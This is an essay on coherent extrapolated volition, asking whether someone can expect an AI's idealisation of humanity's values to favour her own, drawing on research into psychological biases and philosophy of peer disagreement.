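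She might also take fewer precautions. In 2014, Rogers and his colleagues helped send fundraising emails to 660,542 addresses about Florida's election for governor. Half said the Democrats were ahead 44 to 40, and half said they were behind 41 to 42. The emails that showed them ahead brought in 145 donations, and those that showed them behind brought in 196. This is weak evidence about idealisation, because the emails reported current polls and hardly anyone donated in either case. Still, if Ruth is sure that idealised humanity will side with her, she has little reason to bargain over vetoes and disagreement points while she still can.

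### Finding one's own values in other people's true selves

To apply Yudkowsky's phrase "more the people we wished we were", someone has to decide which of a person's conflicting motives to keep. People make similar decisions when they talk about what somebody wants deep down. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers tend to see someone's "true self" in behaviour the observers consider morally good, and that observers' own values influence their judgement of what that true self is.

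Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the experiments with 803 Americans; the originals had 130 and 201 participants. According to Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviewed the project, none of the data existed until reviewers had accepted the plan.

Participants read about people unlike themselves who had changed for the better, for the worse, or in some neutral way such as switching to a different kind of computer. They said whether each change came from the person's true self, meaning the deepest part of their being, or from a "surface self" learned from society. In a story about alcoholism, 65% of participants attributed the change to the true self when it was for the better, compared with 35% when it was for the worse. On average, participants credited the true self with 2.7 of the four good changes they read about,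 2.1 of the four bad ones and 1.5 of the four neutral ones.

Participants still attributed about half of the bad changes to the true self, so these averages don't show that people think everyone is good underneath. The pattern reversed in one story about a boss, where 44% saw his true self in a change for the better and 59% saw it in a change for the worse.

The politics experiment is closer to Ruth's situation. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far a change showed someone's true self emerging.

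| Change in the story | Rating by liberals | Rating by conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Towards liberal values, such as from sexist to egalitarian | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Towards conservative values, such as from atheist to religious | 4.9 | 6.6 |

Lee and Feldman found a much larger political difference than the original experiment had. Their stories did not include the opposite of each change, such as a believer becoming an atheist, so some changes may have seemed more natural than others for reasons unrelated to politics. But liberals and conservatives read the same stories, so this can't easily explain why they disagreed.

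Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who hates Steve but believes that hatred never justifies killing, may seem convincing partly because of this bias. Most readers will feel that the real Fred would be horrified by Steve's murder. Someone from a culture of revenge might say that Fred learned his scruples from a timid society and that only the hatred is really his. Fred's own wish to be less hateful gives the AI a reason to side with his scruples, but many people have no such clear preference among their motives.

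The experiments concerned changes that had already happened, so applying their results to idealisation is an extrapolation. If Tom closed his farm after a sleepless night, Ruth would probably say that this showed the real Tom. If she spent a summer on his farm and started eating bacon, she would be more likely to say that the place had worn her down. Tom could describe both events the other way round. Someone choosing an idealisation procedure could make the same mistake before the AI had idealised anyone, by approving procedures that lead to her own values because they "reveal" what people want and rejecting the rest because they "distort" it.

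### Expecting oneself to stay the same

Ruth may also be wrong about how much she would change. In 2013, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported that people of all ages think they have changed a lot in the past but will change relatively little in the future, which they called the *end of history illusion*. They studied the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants looked back over the previous ten years, and others looked ahead to the next ten. For example, 30-year-olds predicted less change between the ages of 30 and 40 than 40-year-olds remembered.

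The size of the illusion is hard to judge. The comparison relies on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed, particularly if they like to think they have improved. For personality, the researchers also compared people's predictions with a survey that had tested the same Americans twice, about ten years apart, and the predictions fell short of the change it recorded. But two tests will record some change even in a person who has stayed the same, because answers vary from one day to the next.

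People's predictions can also understate how much they expect to change. Suppose Ruth rates the importance of tradition at 5 out of 10, and thinks that in ten years her rating is equally likely to be 3 or 7. If a researcher asks what it will be, her best single answer is 5. The researcher records that she predicts no change, although she expects her rating to move by two points. Asking her directly how much she will change avoids this problem but not the one about memory.

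If the illusion is real, Ruth would overestimate how closely her extrapolated volition would resemble her starting values. She would also overestimate how many other people would share her values after idealisation. When she was 80% sure that her concern for pigs would survive idealisation, Dawes's reasoning led her to expect 60% of idealised people to share it. If she should only have been 60% sure, the same calculation gives 53%. People who underestimate how much ten years of ordinary life will change them could easily underestimate the effects of CEV too, since it would involve much greater change.

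### Thinking oneself better and less biased than others

Lee and Feldman also asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how morally good their own true self and the average person's true self were. They gave themselves 83 and the average person 72. When they rated how morally bad each true self was, they gave themselves 15 and the average person 27.

Some of this difference could be reasonable, because people know more about their own good intentions than about anyone else's. In a 2017 study, Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on traits to do with morality, competence and sociability. After allowing for what participants could sensibly infer about others from knowing themselves, the researchers concluded that nearly everyone still had an inflated view of their own morality, and that the inflation was greater than for the other traits. The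 exact amount depends on their model of what participants could sensibly infer, which others might dispute.

Someone who overrates her own morality will expect idealisation to correct other people's values more than hers. She may also favour a combination rule that gives extra influence to people who take ethics seriously. Many people would probably think they qualify as Yudkowsky's Last Judge, who was supposed to be tolerant and broad-minded.

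The *bias blind spot* makes these errors harder to notice. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described it in 2002, after surveys in which people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. Most members of a group can't all be less biased than its typical member, so some of them must have been wrong, though the surveys can't show which. In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves as better than average insisted that their ratings were accurate even after reading how the bias towards such ratings could have affected them.

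Ruth may recognise these biases more easily in Tom than in herself. This could be a problem for CEV's instruction to extrapolate people "as we wish that extrapolated". People who think that bias mainly affects others will ask for strong corrections to their opponents' perceived faults, and may not think to ask for any to their own.

### An argument about our descendants' values

These biases may also influence careful writers. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) ask whether a future with humanity in it would be better than one without. Their answer depends partly on how our distant descendants' preferences for the world would compare with what "we" would want after idealised reflection. They call these preferences parallel if they agree, anti-parallel if our descendants would value exactly what we would think bad, and orthogonal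 if our descendants would value things that leave us indifferent.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that descendants who care about moral reflection would be better at it than we are, because they would probably be more intelligent, know more facts, and have more philosophy to draw on and more time. Their values would therefore tend to align with the values we would reach through reflection, rather than oppose them. If people's values drift instead, they are much more likely to become unrelated to ours than opposed to them, because there are so many things one could care about. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, for instance, isn't specifically opposed to flourishing life. Our descendants would therefore work for what we value far more often than against it.

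The first inference is suspect. Better conditions for reflection might lead our descendants towards the truth, or towards some other well-considered view, but we need a further argument to show that our own reflection would lead to the same place. Someone with very different values could be just as encouraged by the same list of advantages.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz take some precautions against these biases. They compare our descendants' values with the values we would hold after reflection, not our present ones. They admit that the overlap is hard to estimate and that human values might not converge. They also warn that people at every stage of moral change tend to find their current values obviously correct, and recommend more moral uncertainty than feels natural.

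They also accept that this part of their case will be less convincing to people who expect their reflected values to be unusual, which may include Ruth. One of their examples is about her subject. Conservationists want to preserve ecosystems and don't want animals to suffer, so their preferences are orthogonal to those of someone who wants to relieve suffering in the wild. The two groups would still disagree about what to do with a forest, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that they could find a compromise, which would be much harder if one group actually wanted the suffering. Indifference can still do a lot of damage, and they point out that people built factory farms because they wanted meat, without wishing to hurt animals.

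Anthony DiGiovanni, who gives special importance to preventing extreme suffering, objects that the argument supports a weaker claim than its proponents need. Future people may understand ethics better than we do, and so make better decisions, without the future being good overall. He also argues that evolution and culture favour the wish to continue and spread life, because groups without it tend to disappear. Any civilisation that lasted long enough to settle other planets would probably have this wish, whether or not it was justified, and might spread suffering along with life.

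In a rough calculation of whether humans would relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe than they would create, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that our descendants would spend 40 times as much on goals parallel to our reflected preferences as on goals opposed to them. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be 10 at most, and lowering it to 10 reverses the result. There is no data from which to derive either figure, so the hopes and fears of whoever chooses one can easily influence the choice.

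DiGiovanni's own expectations could also be biased. He suggests that many people who care about the long-term future may come to share his focus on suffering when they reflect, and he attributes some of the resistance to wishful thinking and a desire to avoid seeming gloomy. He also lists things that might bias people towards his view, such as humans having so far experienced greater depths of suffering than heights of happiness.

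A bias may explain why someone on either side holds a belief, and it may give others less reason to trust that belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Americans who supported same-sex marriage in the 1990s and expected the public to come to agree with them were right, even if many of them would have expected this regardless of the evidence. But people on the losing side of other disputes have been just as confident, so confidence alone is weak evidence that opinion will move someone's way.

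### How to test the bias directly

These experiments did not test people's predictions about the values of an idealised population, and no published study seems to have done so. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by recruiting people who oppose pig farming and people who accept it. They could randomly assign each participant one of three questions: how many people oppose pig farming today, how many will oppose it in 20 years, or how many would oppose it if everyone knew the relevant facts, had heard the best arguments on both sides and had spent years thinking about them.

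The researchers would then measure how far apart the two camps were on each question. If they differed by 10 points about today, 25 about the future and 45 about idealised people, at least one camp would be badly wrong about idealised people. The camps' average error on that question would be at least 22.5 points, whatever the right answer was. If the gap stayed at 10 points on all three questions, the false consensus effect could explain all of it, and there would be no sign that imagining idealisation made people's predictions more self-serving.

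Researchers could also run a smaller test by holding a week-long deliberative poll about pigs and asking both camps to predict the result beforehand. A week is a poor substitute for idealisation, but Ruth and Tom could see whose prediction was wrong.

The closest evidence may be a 2012 study by Lee Ross, Yphtach Lelkes and Alexandra Russell. As Rogers summarises it, liberal and conservative Christians both believe that Jesus would share their politics if he were alive today. Christians regard Jesus as far wiser and better than themselves, so asking what he would think resembles asking what an idealised person would think. But they also have a special reason to want his agreement, because a Christian who thought that Jesus opposed her politics would be under pressure to change her politics or her faith. Ruth would be under much less pressure if she concluded that idealised Tom would still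 raise pigs.

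## Whether anyone may assume their values are privileged, or merely typical

Ruth could correct for all these biases and still believe that her values are privileged. She might mean that they are more likely than other people's to be correct, that they are closer to where reflection leads, or that they will have more influence on the procedure. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

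Suppose the company that builds the AI gives its chief executive half the votes. He then has more influence than anyone else, but this does not make his values correct, and a wiser version of him might drop them. Conversely, if there are moral facts, Ruth could be right about pigs and still be in a small minority after idealisation, because the procedure might have left people more open to clever arguments than to sound ones.

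To claim that her values are correct, Ruth needs arguments about morality itself, or signs that she judges moral questions well. To claim that reflection leads towards them, she needs evidence about how people's values change when they learn more and think longer. She can settle the question of influence by reading the rules and finding out who wrote them. Anyone who denies that her values are privileged needs evidence too. Tom would have to show, for example, that people who think hard about animals usually move away from her view, or that everyone gets an equal vote.

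Being correct is connected to being where reflection leads if reflection tends to bring people to the truth. Suppose Ruth is 60% sure that her values are correct. She thinks the procedure has a 70% chance of ending at them if they are correct and a 10% chance if they are not. The probability that it ends at them is then

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46

She should think that her values are probably right and that the procedure will probably end with different ones. If reflection had no tendency towards the truth, the procedure would be equally likely to reach her values whether or not they were right, so her confidence in them would not affect her forecast.

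### Five groups that each expect to win

Suppose five groups hold incompatible values, and each thinks the procedure has a 60% chance of ending at its own. These probabilities add up to 300%, but at most one group can be right. If each group paid 60 cents for a ticket that returned a dollar if the procedure ended at its values, the groups would pay three dollars in total and get back at most one.

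The probabilities of five incompatible outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%, so the groups' estimates are too high by at least 40 points on average. But this doesn't show which groups are too confident. The group with the winning ticket makes 40 cents, and its estimate may even have been too low. If one group of astronomers and four groups of astrologers each gave 60% to a different date for the next eclipse, the astronomers would have no reason to lower their estimate to 20%.

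Every group may also have reasoned well from what it knew. Suppose each began by treating the five outcomes as equally likely, then found its own evidence, such as a thoughtful opponent who changed sides after years of doubt. Suppose this evidence was six times as likely if the procedure would end at that group's values as if it would not. The group's odds then rise from 1:4 to 6:4, or from 20% to 60%. When the groups meet and find that each has an equally impressive convert, the five pieces of evidence cancel out and everyone should return to 20%. A group that still says 60% has to explain why its own convert is stronger evidence than each of the other four.

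The argument works only if the outcomes are mutually exclusive. If each of the five groups expects only a result it can accept, all five may be right, and their probabilities can add up to 300% without contradiction.

### Disagreement with an equally good judge

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which two people who respect each other's judgement reach opposite conclusions. In an example from Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), two friends watch a horse race. One is confident that Horse A won, and the other is equally confident that Horse B did. Before the race, each considered the other an *epistemic peer*, by which Elga means that they thought the two of them would be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagreed. He argues that each should give the other's opinion the same weight as their own.

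Elga supports this "equal weight view" by considering the alternative. Suppose you were entitled to be 70% confident that you are right whenever you and your friend disagree about a race. After a hundred disagreements, you would conclude that you had been right about seventy times and were the better judge, without having learned the result of any race. Elga thinks this would be absurd even if you really had judged the races better, because comparing your opinions with your friend's would not reveal that.

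Someone who gives equal weight to a friend's judgment can still find some answers more plausible than others. In a case from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends divide the bill for a modest dinner, and one says that each owes $28 while the other says $280. The first may trust her own answer, because she would have said beforehand that if a friend's answer ever seemed crazy to her, the friend had probably made the mistake. Christensen requires her to judge how the disagreement arose without relying on her side of it. Under this requirement, Ruth may discount Tom's opinion because he was tired or had not seen the research, but not because she thinks he is wrong about pigs.

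In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2010) objects that what a person should believe depends on all her evidence, including the original evidence, which still counts after she learns that a peer disagrees. He had earlier argued for a stronger view, that whichever peer judged the evidence correctly will typically be the more reasonable one. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* takes his challenge seriously, because some evidence could give one peer a reason to favour her own opinion, but concludes that something close to equal weight must be correct.

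Kelly's objection seems right. If Ruth has read ten careful studies of how pigs behave, they do not become worthless when Tom reads them and is unpersuaded. But Kelly's point helps her less than it seems to, because she and Tom disagree partly about who has judged the studies correctly. If Tom has misjudged them, he is probably about as sure of his judgment as she is of hers.

### Whether Ruth and Tom share any neutral ground

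Elga thinks the equal weight view doesn't require people to give up nearly all their moral and political convictions, even though intelligent friends disagree about them. In his example, two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may ever let a very sick infant die, and whether rights are central to ethics. Even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is usually wrong about related questions, so she does not count Beth as a peer on abortion.

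One could object that Ann should set aside her opinions on the whole cluster of questions, since Beth disputes them all. Elga replies that Ann would then have too little left to form a definite opinion of Beth as a judge of ethics. Ann might know that Beth is good at mathematics, but whether that helps with moral questions is partly a moral question.

On Elga's account, Ruth and Tom may each remain confident that the other is wrong. They may even become more confident after hearing each other out, if each thinks the other is usually wrong about such things. If both go from 60% to 70%, their probabilities add up to 140%, so between them they are overconfident by at least 40 points, yet on this account neither has to lower their confidence. Elga shows at most that neither has to defer to the other. Ruth needs a further reason to think her position is privileged, because Tom could use the same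 argument for his.

Ruth and Tom may have more neutral ways to judge each other's reliability when they predict what idealised people would want, since this is a question about psychology. They could compare their records at predicting the results of earlier deliberative polls, or find a third person whose forecasts they both respect. If she gives an 80% probability to well-informed people turning against pig farms, he gives 20%, and neither has the better record, they should both move a long way towards the middle. Even if Ruth need not treat Tom as a peer about morality, that is no reason for her not to treat him as one about the forecast.

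Ruth may also disagree with her own idealised self, and Elga applies his account to a person's future opinions as well. He imagines a weather forecaster who does not know that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. If he trusts her judgement completely, he should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. In symbols, where P is his probability function, P′ is hers, H is any claim about the weather and X is his extra information,

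P(H | she has P′) = P′(H | X)

He thinks people should rarely trust anyone this much. If the forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, for example, he would conclude she was crazy. How far you should trust a future self depends partly on how many background opinions you share. After something like a religious conversion, each self may reasonably distrust the other. If we extend this from beliefs to values, Ruth has good reason to listen to idealised Ruth about what pigs feel. But if idealisation has changed most of her outlook, she has less reason to accept idealised Ruth's opinion of how much those feelings matter.

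The number of people who disagree with Ruth also matters, but only insofar as they judged independently. Elga accepts that the opinions of 99 independent peers should far outweigh one person's. Suppose everyone has a 60% chance of judging a yes-or-no question correctly, and 15 people out of 20 disagree with Ruth and four others. Each extra vote multiplies the odds by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so a majority of ten makes the odds about 58 to 1 against her. But if all 15 repeated what one teacher told them, they count as one judgement, and the odds favour Ruth's side by about 5 to 1. Most people who accept eating meat grew up with it, so their judgements are far from independent. Ruth's friends in the movement have all read the same few books, so their judgements aren't independent either.

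### Values traced to an upbringing

The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between truths that depend only on the meanings of words and those that depend on the world, while philosophers who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he seemed to hold his view because of where he had studied. Ruth could likewise be disturbed that her values seem to come from her suburban childhood, and Tom that his seem to come from his farm.

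In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asks when such a discovery should make a person less confident. In her main example, you take part in an experiment, read data about pet therapy and conclude that it helps sick elderly patients. The experimenters then write to say that they showed half the participants hidden images that made them misread the data, and that they can't tell you which half you were in. You can't reassure yourself by reasoning that, because pet therapy works, you must have been in the half that wasn't shown the images.

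She proposes that a person should lower her confidence to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. "Independent" means the reason must not rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. Both before and after he enrolled, Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers. If there is a fact about the distinction, one of the schools was leading its students to a false view, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. But if he had known that Harvard's professors were far more charismatic than Oxford's, and so more likely to sway their students, he could reasonably have kept his view.

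White, in *You just believe that because*, gives less weight to such discoveries. According to Vavova, he thinks they worry us only because they remind us that intelligent people disagree, or would have disagreed. He also suspects that the worry rests on a principle that leads to general scepticism, because nobody can show that her reasoning is reliable without using some of it. Vavova answers that her principle requires a person to respond to evidence that she is unreliable, but not to prove that she is reliable. If a friend remarks that you might be a brain in a vat, you can carry on as before, but not if he confesses that he tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in one.

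Suppose a survey finds that 40% of people from suburbs and 10% of people from farms oppose raising pigs for slaughter. If there is a correct answer, at least one of these backgrounds is misleading many people. Ruth can point out that farmers have money at stake, which biases people's judgement on many questions unrelated to pigs. Tom can reply that he has spent thousands of days with pigs and she has spent a few afternoons. Both reasons are independent in Vavova's sense. To find out which matters more, one could ask people who grew up on pig farms and now earn their living elsewhere, since they have the experience without the financial interest.

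Tom's reply also shows that a person's background can be a source of knowledge as well as bias. *Not So Irrelevant* (Brinkerhoff 2024) finds that two branches of epistemology seem to conflict over how to treat the influence of religion, gender, nationality and similar characteristics on people's beliefs. Being able to explain where someone's values came from is therefore not enough reason to discount them.

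Some values may be too basic to test in this way. Vavova imagines that everything Cohen believes rests on the disputed distinction. If he set it aside, he would have no beliefs left to help him judge whether he was mistaken, so Vavova's principle doesn't require him to give it up. Ruth's belief that suffering is bad may be almost this basic, but her view of how pig farming compares with other wrongs is not.

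Facts about upbringing are also evidence about where reflection leads. If people from farms and suburbs still disagreed after years of study, it would be harder for either Ruth or Tom to claim that reflection leads everyone to the values they themselves hold. If most of the difference disappeared, they would learn more from which way people's values had moved than from anything they know about their own childhoods.

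### Priors with a common origin

Ruth might say that she and Tom have the same evidence but different *priors*, the probabilities a person assigns before looking at the evidence. Hanson (2006) argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that different priors rarely justify a disagreement. He describes two astronomers who know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and who attribute this to their priors. Each then has to explain why his own prior should be the better guide to the size of the universe.

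Suppose Ruth's prior gives an 80% probability to well-informed people turning against pig farming, and Tom's gives 20%. Suppose they also agree that a random shuffle of genes made her hopeful about other people's sympathy and him doubtful, and that it could as easily have gone the other way. Hanson asks each of them to imagine what they would have believed before learning how the shuffle came out. He calls this a "pre-prior", and requires it to fit the prior that the person ended up with. If q is Ruth's pre-prior and E is any event, then

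q(E | Ruth got prior p and Tom got prior p′) = p(E)

Ruth's pre-prior must therefore put the probability of people turning against pig farming at 80% if she got the hopeful genes and Tom got the doubtful ones, and at 20% if they got each other's. But she doesn't believe that who got which genes has anything to do with what well-informed people would conclude about pigs. The probability should then be the same in both cases, so she and Tom should have had the same prior. To keep her 80%, she would have to believe that she was more likely to get the hopeful genes if people would in fact turn against pig farming, and that Tom's prior is no further evidence once she knows her own.

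Hanson thinks the same difficulty arises if people get their priors by copying the adults around them. Some children may learn more than others from what they see, but that gives them different information rather than a reason to start from different priors. A tendency shared by the whole species might be acceptable on his account, but Ruth and Tom would both have it, so it would not favour her over him.

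The argument is elegant, but in this pure form it applies to very few real disputes. Ruth and Tom have read different things and talked to different people, and nobody can separate their priors from everything they have learned since. One can also doubt that a person's beliefs must be justified from a standpoint she never occupied. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post written twelve years after the paper came out, Hanson reports that the paper had only 17 citations, so it has not had much scrutiny. The argument also doesn't determine which probability Ruth and Tom should share, so they could agree and both be too hopeful.

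It also applies to probabilities, and caring about something is different from assigning it a probability. Suppose a random shuffle of genes made one brother love aniseed and the other hate it. Neither is mistaken, and neither has a reason to change what he eats. But if each predicts that most people will come to share his taste once they have tried enough aniseed, they disagree about a fact, and the shuffle gives neither a reason to trust his own prediction over his brother's.

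### Assuming that one is typical

Even if Ruth assumes only that her values are no more likely to prevail than anyone else's, she has to decide who "anyone else" is. Statisticians call such a comparison group a *reference class*, and Ruth belongs to many. In Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey, most ethicists condemned regularly eating the meat of mammals, but most other professors did not. If Ruth taught ethics, she could truthfully call her own condemnation of it typical of ethicists or unusual among professors.

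Counting sets of values instead of people does not avoid the problem. With five groups and no other information, each might get a 20% chance. Suppose one group, the animal advocates, splits in two over whether to help wild animals. There are now six groups with a 17% chance each, so the advocates' combined chance has risen from 20% to 33% because they disagreed. Ruth should distrust any default that she could shift in her favour by disagreeing with her allies.

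Equal chances are reasonable only while she knows nothing that distinguishes the groups, and she usually knows something. If she knows that few people share her view today, she should expect less influence under a rule that weights views by how many people hold them, and she should expect fewer people to begin their idealisation from views close to hers. This is only moderate evidence about where they would end up, because a view can be rare either because people considered and rejected it or because hardly anyone has heard of it. She should find out which.

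Long reflection can count in her favour. If she has thought about animals for twenty years and met most of the arguments, she may have fewer surprises left than someone who has never considered the subject. It would be stronger evidence if people who started from many different positions, including Tom's, tended to end up near hers. Her own steadiness is weaker evidence, because she could have picked a side early and judged every later argument from that side.

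Helping to build the system is evidence only of influence over it. Someone who writes the combination rule or draws up the list of voters can reasonably expect more say than a stranger if nobody stops them, but they would struggle to justify it to everybody else. In Arbital's example, Alice asks Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, as a matter of justice, to have the AI carry out her extrapolated volition rather than Bob's. She has little basis for this request before anyone has computed the results. She would have to persuade the other three that her extrapolated volition is more likely than Bob's to agree with theirs, and at that point they might as well extrapolate everyone's volition. If Alice worked harder on the AI than Bob did, she might deserve a fee or some gratitude, but that isn't a reason for Carol to expect Alice's values to suit her.

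### A minority focused on suffering

Suppose Ruth comes to believe that preventing extreme suffering matters more than everything else combined, and that 2% of people agree with her. She may have good arguments. Agony is as clear an example of something bad as anyone could name, and she may doubt that any amount of pleasure for one creature could make up for another's agony.

Ruth's closest opponents are probably classical utilitarians, who agree with her about most moral questions but think that enough happiness can outweigh suffering. By Elga's standard, they are much better candidates for peers than Tom is, so their disagreement should reduce her confidence more than his does. This is slightly awkward, because it means people should be humblest towards their allies and least humble towards those on the opposite side. But it seems right that when someone accepts nearly all of Ruth's premises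 and still rejects her conclusion, she should re-examine the point where they disagree.

Whether reflection leads people towards Ruth's view is a separate question. Suppose 1,000 people take a long course in ethics, and 20 of them share her view at the start. By the end, 15 of those 20 still hold it, and 49 of the other 980 have adopted it. Support has risen from 20 people to 64, so Ruth can truthfully say that reflection more than tripled it. The comparison follows the same people throughout, so the rise cannot come from suffering-focused people being more likely to take up ethics.

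She might conclude that nearly everyone would agree with her if they only reflected for long enough. But in these figures 5% of those outside the group join in each round and 25% of those inside leave. If that continued, support would stop growing at the share s where the people joining balance the people leaving:

0.05 × (1 − s) = 0.25 × s, so s = 1/6

About 17% of people would then hold the view, and after enough rounds someone who began with it would be no more likely to hold it than someone who began without it. If people became more settled over time, and only 5% of those who held the view gave it up each round, the share of people holding it would level off at one half. Ruth therefore needs to know how many people give the view up as well as how many adopt it. Those who give it up are easy to overlook because they also stop coming to the meetings.

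These figures are invented, and no one has followed people through enough reflection to measure the real ones. Without that data, Ruth could reasonably expect her view to become more common than it is now, because most people have never heard the case for it. Expecting a majority would be much harder to justify. Anthony DiGiovanni's suggestion that many people who care about the long-term future may come to share his focus on suffering is a similar forecast and needs the same kind of evidence.

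Her influence might differ from both figures. If a few of the procedure's designers share her priorities, she could have far more say than 2% of the population would normally get. If the AI counts only currently popular moral theories, she could have none.

### What anti-realism changes

Ruth's claim that her values are more likely to be correct has a straightforward meaning if there are moral facts. If there are none, her values are still privileged in one respect, because she judges everything by them, including other people's values. A world that Tom designed will therefore usually look worse to her than one she designed, and Tom, judging by his own values, will just as easily reach the opposite conclusion.

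In Arbital's theory, "right" refers to the speaker's own extrapolated volition at that moment, so each person has a standard of this kind. If a drug made Ruth indifferent to animals, cruelty to pigs would not become right in the sense she uses the word today. But when Tom uses the word, it refers to his own extrapolated volition. If their volitions differ on pig farming, Ruth can truly say that it is wrong and Tom can truly say that it is not, and neither uses the word more correctly than the other.

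This affects how far she should give way to people who disagree with her. Elga writes about factual claims, and tells readers who doubt that moral claims are factual to substitute another example for abortion. If Ruth is an anti-realist, she does not have to care less about pigs when she learns that Tom cares less about them, just as the brother who loves aniseed does not have to like it less. But she can still be wrong about what she would want after idealisation, and other people may judge this better than she does, such as a sister who has watched her change her mind for thirty years.

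Ruth's values come out best by her own standard whether everyone's reflection leads to them or nobody's does, so this kind of privilege doesn't let her predict what other people would value after reflection. Similarly, someone who uses her own height as a unit of length is exactly one unit tall, but she doesn't learn from this how tall anybody else is. What idealised Tom wants will depend on his psychology, the procedure and perhaps the order in which he hears the arguments. Ruth's own case is some evidence about his, since they are both human, but only a little.

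A moral realist who trusts the procedure can also argue that if Ruth's values are correct and reflection tends towards the truth, other people will tend to reach them. This is how her 60% confidence could raise her forecast in the earlier calculation. An anti-realist can't use this argument, because on her view no independent truth draws idealised people towards her values. She can be certain that her extrapolated volition determines what is valuable relative to her, and still have no idea how many people will want the same things.

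## Whether to accept a shared procedure that may not favour one's own values

Ruth can't predict whether the procedure will favour her values, but the group building the AI still wants to know whether she supports it. Refusing would leave the decision to whoever builds a powerful AI without her agreement. She should compare the procedure with that outcome rather than with an AI that puts animals first, which refusing would not get her.

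### Tomasik's critique and the replies

Brian Tomasik considered a similar decision in the 2013 critique that Pablo Stafforini posted for him. He would have welcomed a reasonable extrapolation of his own values, but he did not want humanity's values extrapolated. Some people would like to create new universes in laboratories because it would be cool, and some believe that sinful children should burn forever. Tomasik hoped such views would disappear once people understood what they implied, but he doubted that all of them would. For example, some non-religious opponents of abortion have thought about it as long and hard as its defenders have.

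He suggested that CEV might do harm, by his standards, if it made a universe full of paperclips less likely, because such a universe might contain far less suffering than one shaped by humanity's idealised values.

He also thought that nobody would ever build CEV. An army would want an AI that kept its country dominant, and a company's AI would reflect the values of the few people in charge of it. Tomasik therefore preferred to make concern for wild animals so mainstream that even generals and executives would share it to some degree. He compared campaigning for CEV to campaigning for free speech, which is worthwhile but already popular, and thought that someone with a neglected cause does more good by promoting that cause. This strategy needs time, and he assumed that powerful AI was 50 to 100 years away. If it arrives sooner, the people in charge of it will probably feel about animals much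 as people do now. Ruth would then have more reason to want a procedure that at least lets them learn more first.

In a comment on Pablo Stafforini's post, jimrandomh objected to excluding anyone's values in advance. He warned that exclusion would make people race to launch an AI first, and that mistakes made in the race would matter far more than almost any slight difference in values. He preferred to include abhorrent values and hope that idealisation would remove them or that other people's values would cancel them out. On abortion, he imagined that the wish for choice would prevail, but the AI would arrange for most pregnancies to be wanted, so the conflict would rarely come up. Another commenter pointed out that this already assumes the AI gives the unborn no say.

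JGWeissman refused to give up a wonderful future just because someone in it might use a tiny fraction of its computing power to simulate animals that suffer. Tomasik answered that he gives suffering more weight against happiness than most people do, so he didn't think the happiness would outweigh the suffering. They could have agreed on every forecast about CEV and still disagreed about whether to support it.

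TheOtherDave expected CEV to do something that would make him uncomfortable, just as he might dislike the diet that best met his nutritional needs. BerryPick6 replied that people put up with an unpleasant diet because their other values favour it, and saw no comparable reason to accept values one doesn't hold. Mestroyer had such a reason. He would have preferred his own extrapolated volition to control the universe, but he knew this would not happen, and he thought CEV would probably turn out tolerably well.

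Tomasik moved towards a similar position in 2013 and 2014. He still worried about what a CEV might conclude and doubted that anyone would build a pure one. But he had become more sympathetic to its spirit, because cooperation means giving up some of what one wants "in order to avoid getting nothing at all". This shift doesn't require any change in his values. He seems to have started comparing CEV with what he could expect if every faction fought for itself, rather than with an AI that shared his values.

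### Why Alice cannot ask for an AI of her own

Even if Alice could show Carol and Dennis that her extrapolated volition is closer to theirs than Bob's is, each of them would still have reason to prefer their own. Carol and Dennis would face the same objection if they asked for an AI based on their own volitions. Extrapolating everybody is therefore what Arbital calls a Schelling point, an option that people are likely to settle on because it stands out.

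This agreement is easiest to reach before the AI has produced any results. Once Alice knew that her values would lose, she would have a reason to dispute the method. She, Bob and Carol should therefore decide now, before the AI exists, what Dennis and Evelyn will do with it, and set up checks to hold them to that decision.

Arbital describes CEV as far too difficult for anyone's first powerful AI. It recommends that the first one carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and that people agree beforehand to attempt CEV afterwards. This order is sensible for safety but risky for Ruth. Once the first AI works, its builders may no longer need other people's money, skill or tolerance, and she would have to rely on their honesty or on checks that still bind them.

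The commenter who doubted that equal votes were an obvious choice proposed preventing conflict instead by giving each person enough influence that they have no reason to break the agreement. People with more power to disrupt the project would get more influence. The commenter also wondered what a new dictator who wanted to be decent should do. The dictator could share out all resources equally or leave everyone with what they have, and people could fairly object to either. If the future is rich enough, the choice hardly matters to someone who just wants a happy, normal life, but it matters to Ruth because she wants something to happen in the rest of the world.

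### Whether inclusion is a moral question or a bargain

*Moral alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Ronen Bar with proposing that people explicitly align AI to be a positive force for all sentient beings. The writer had previously assumed that animals would benefit anyway because humans care about them.

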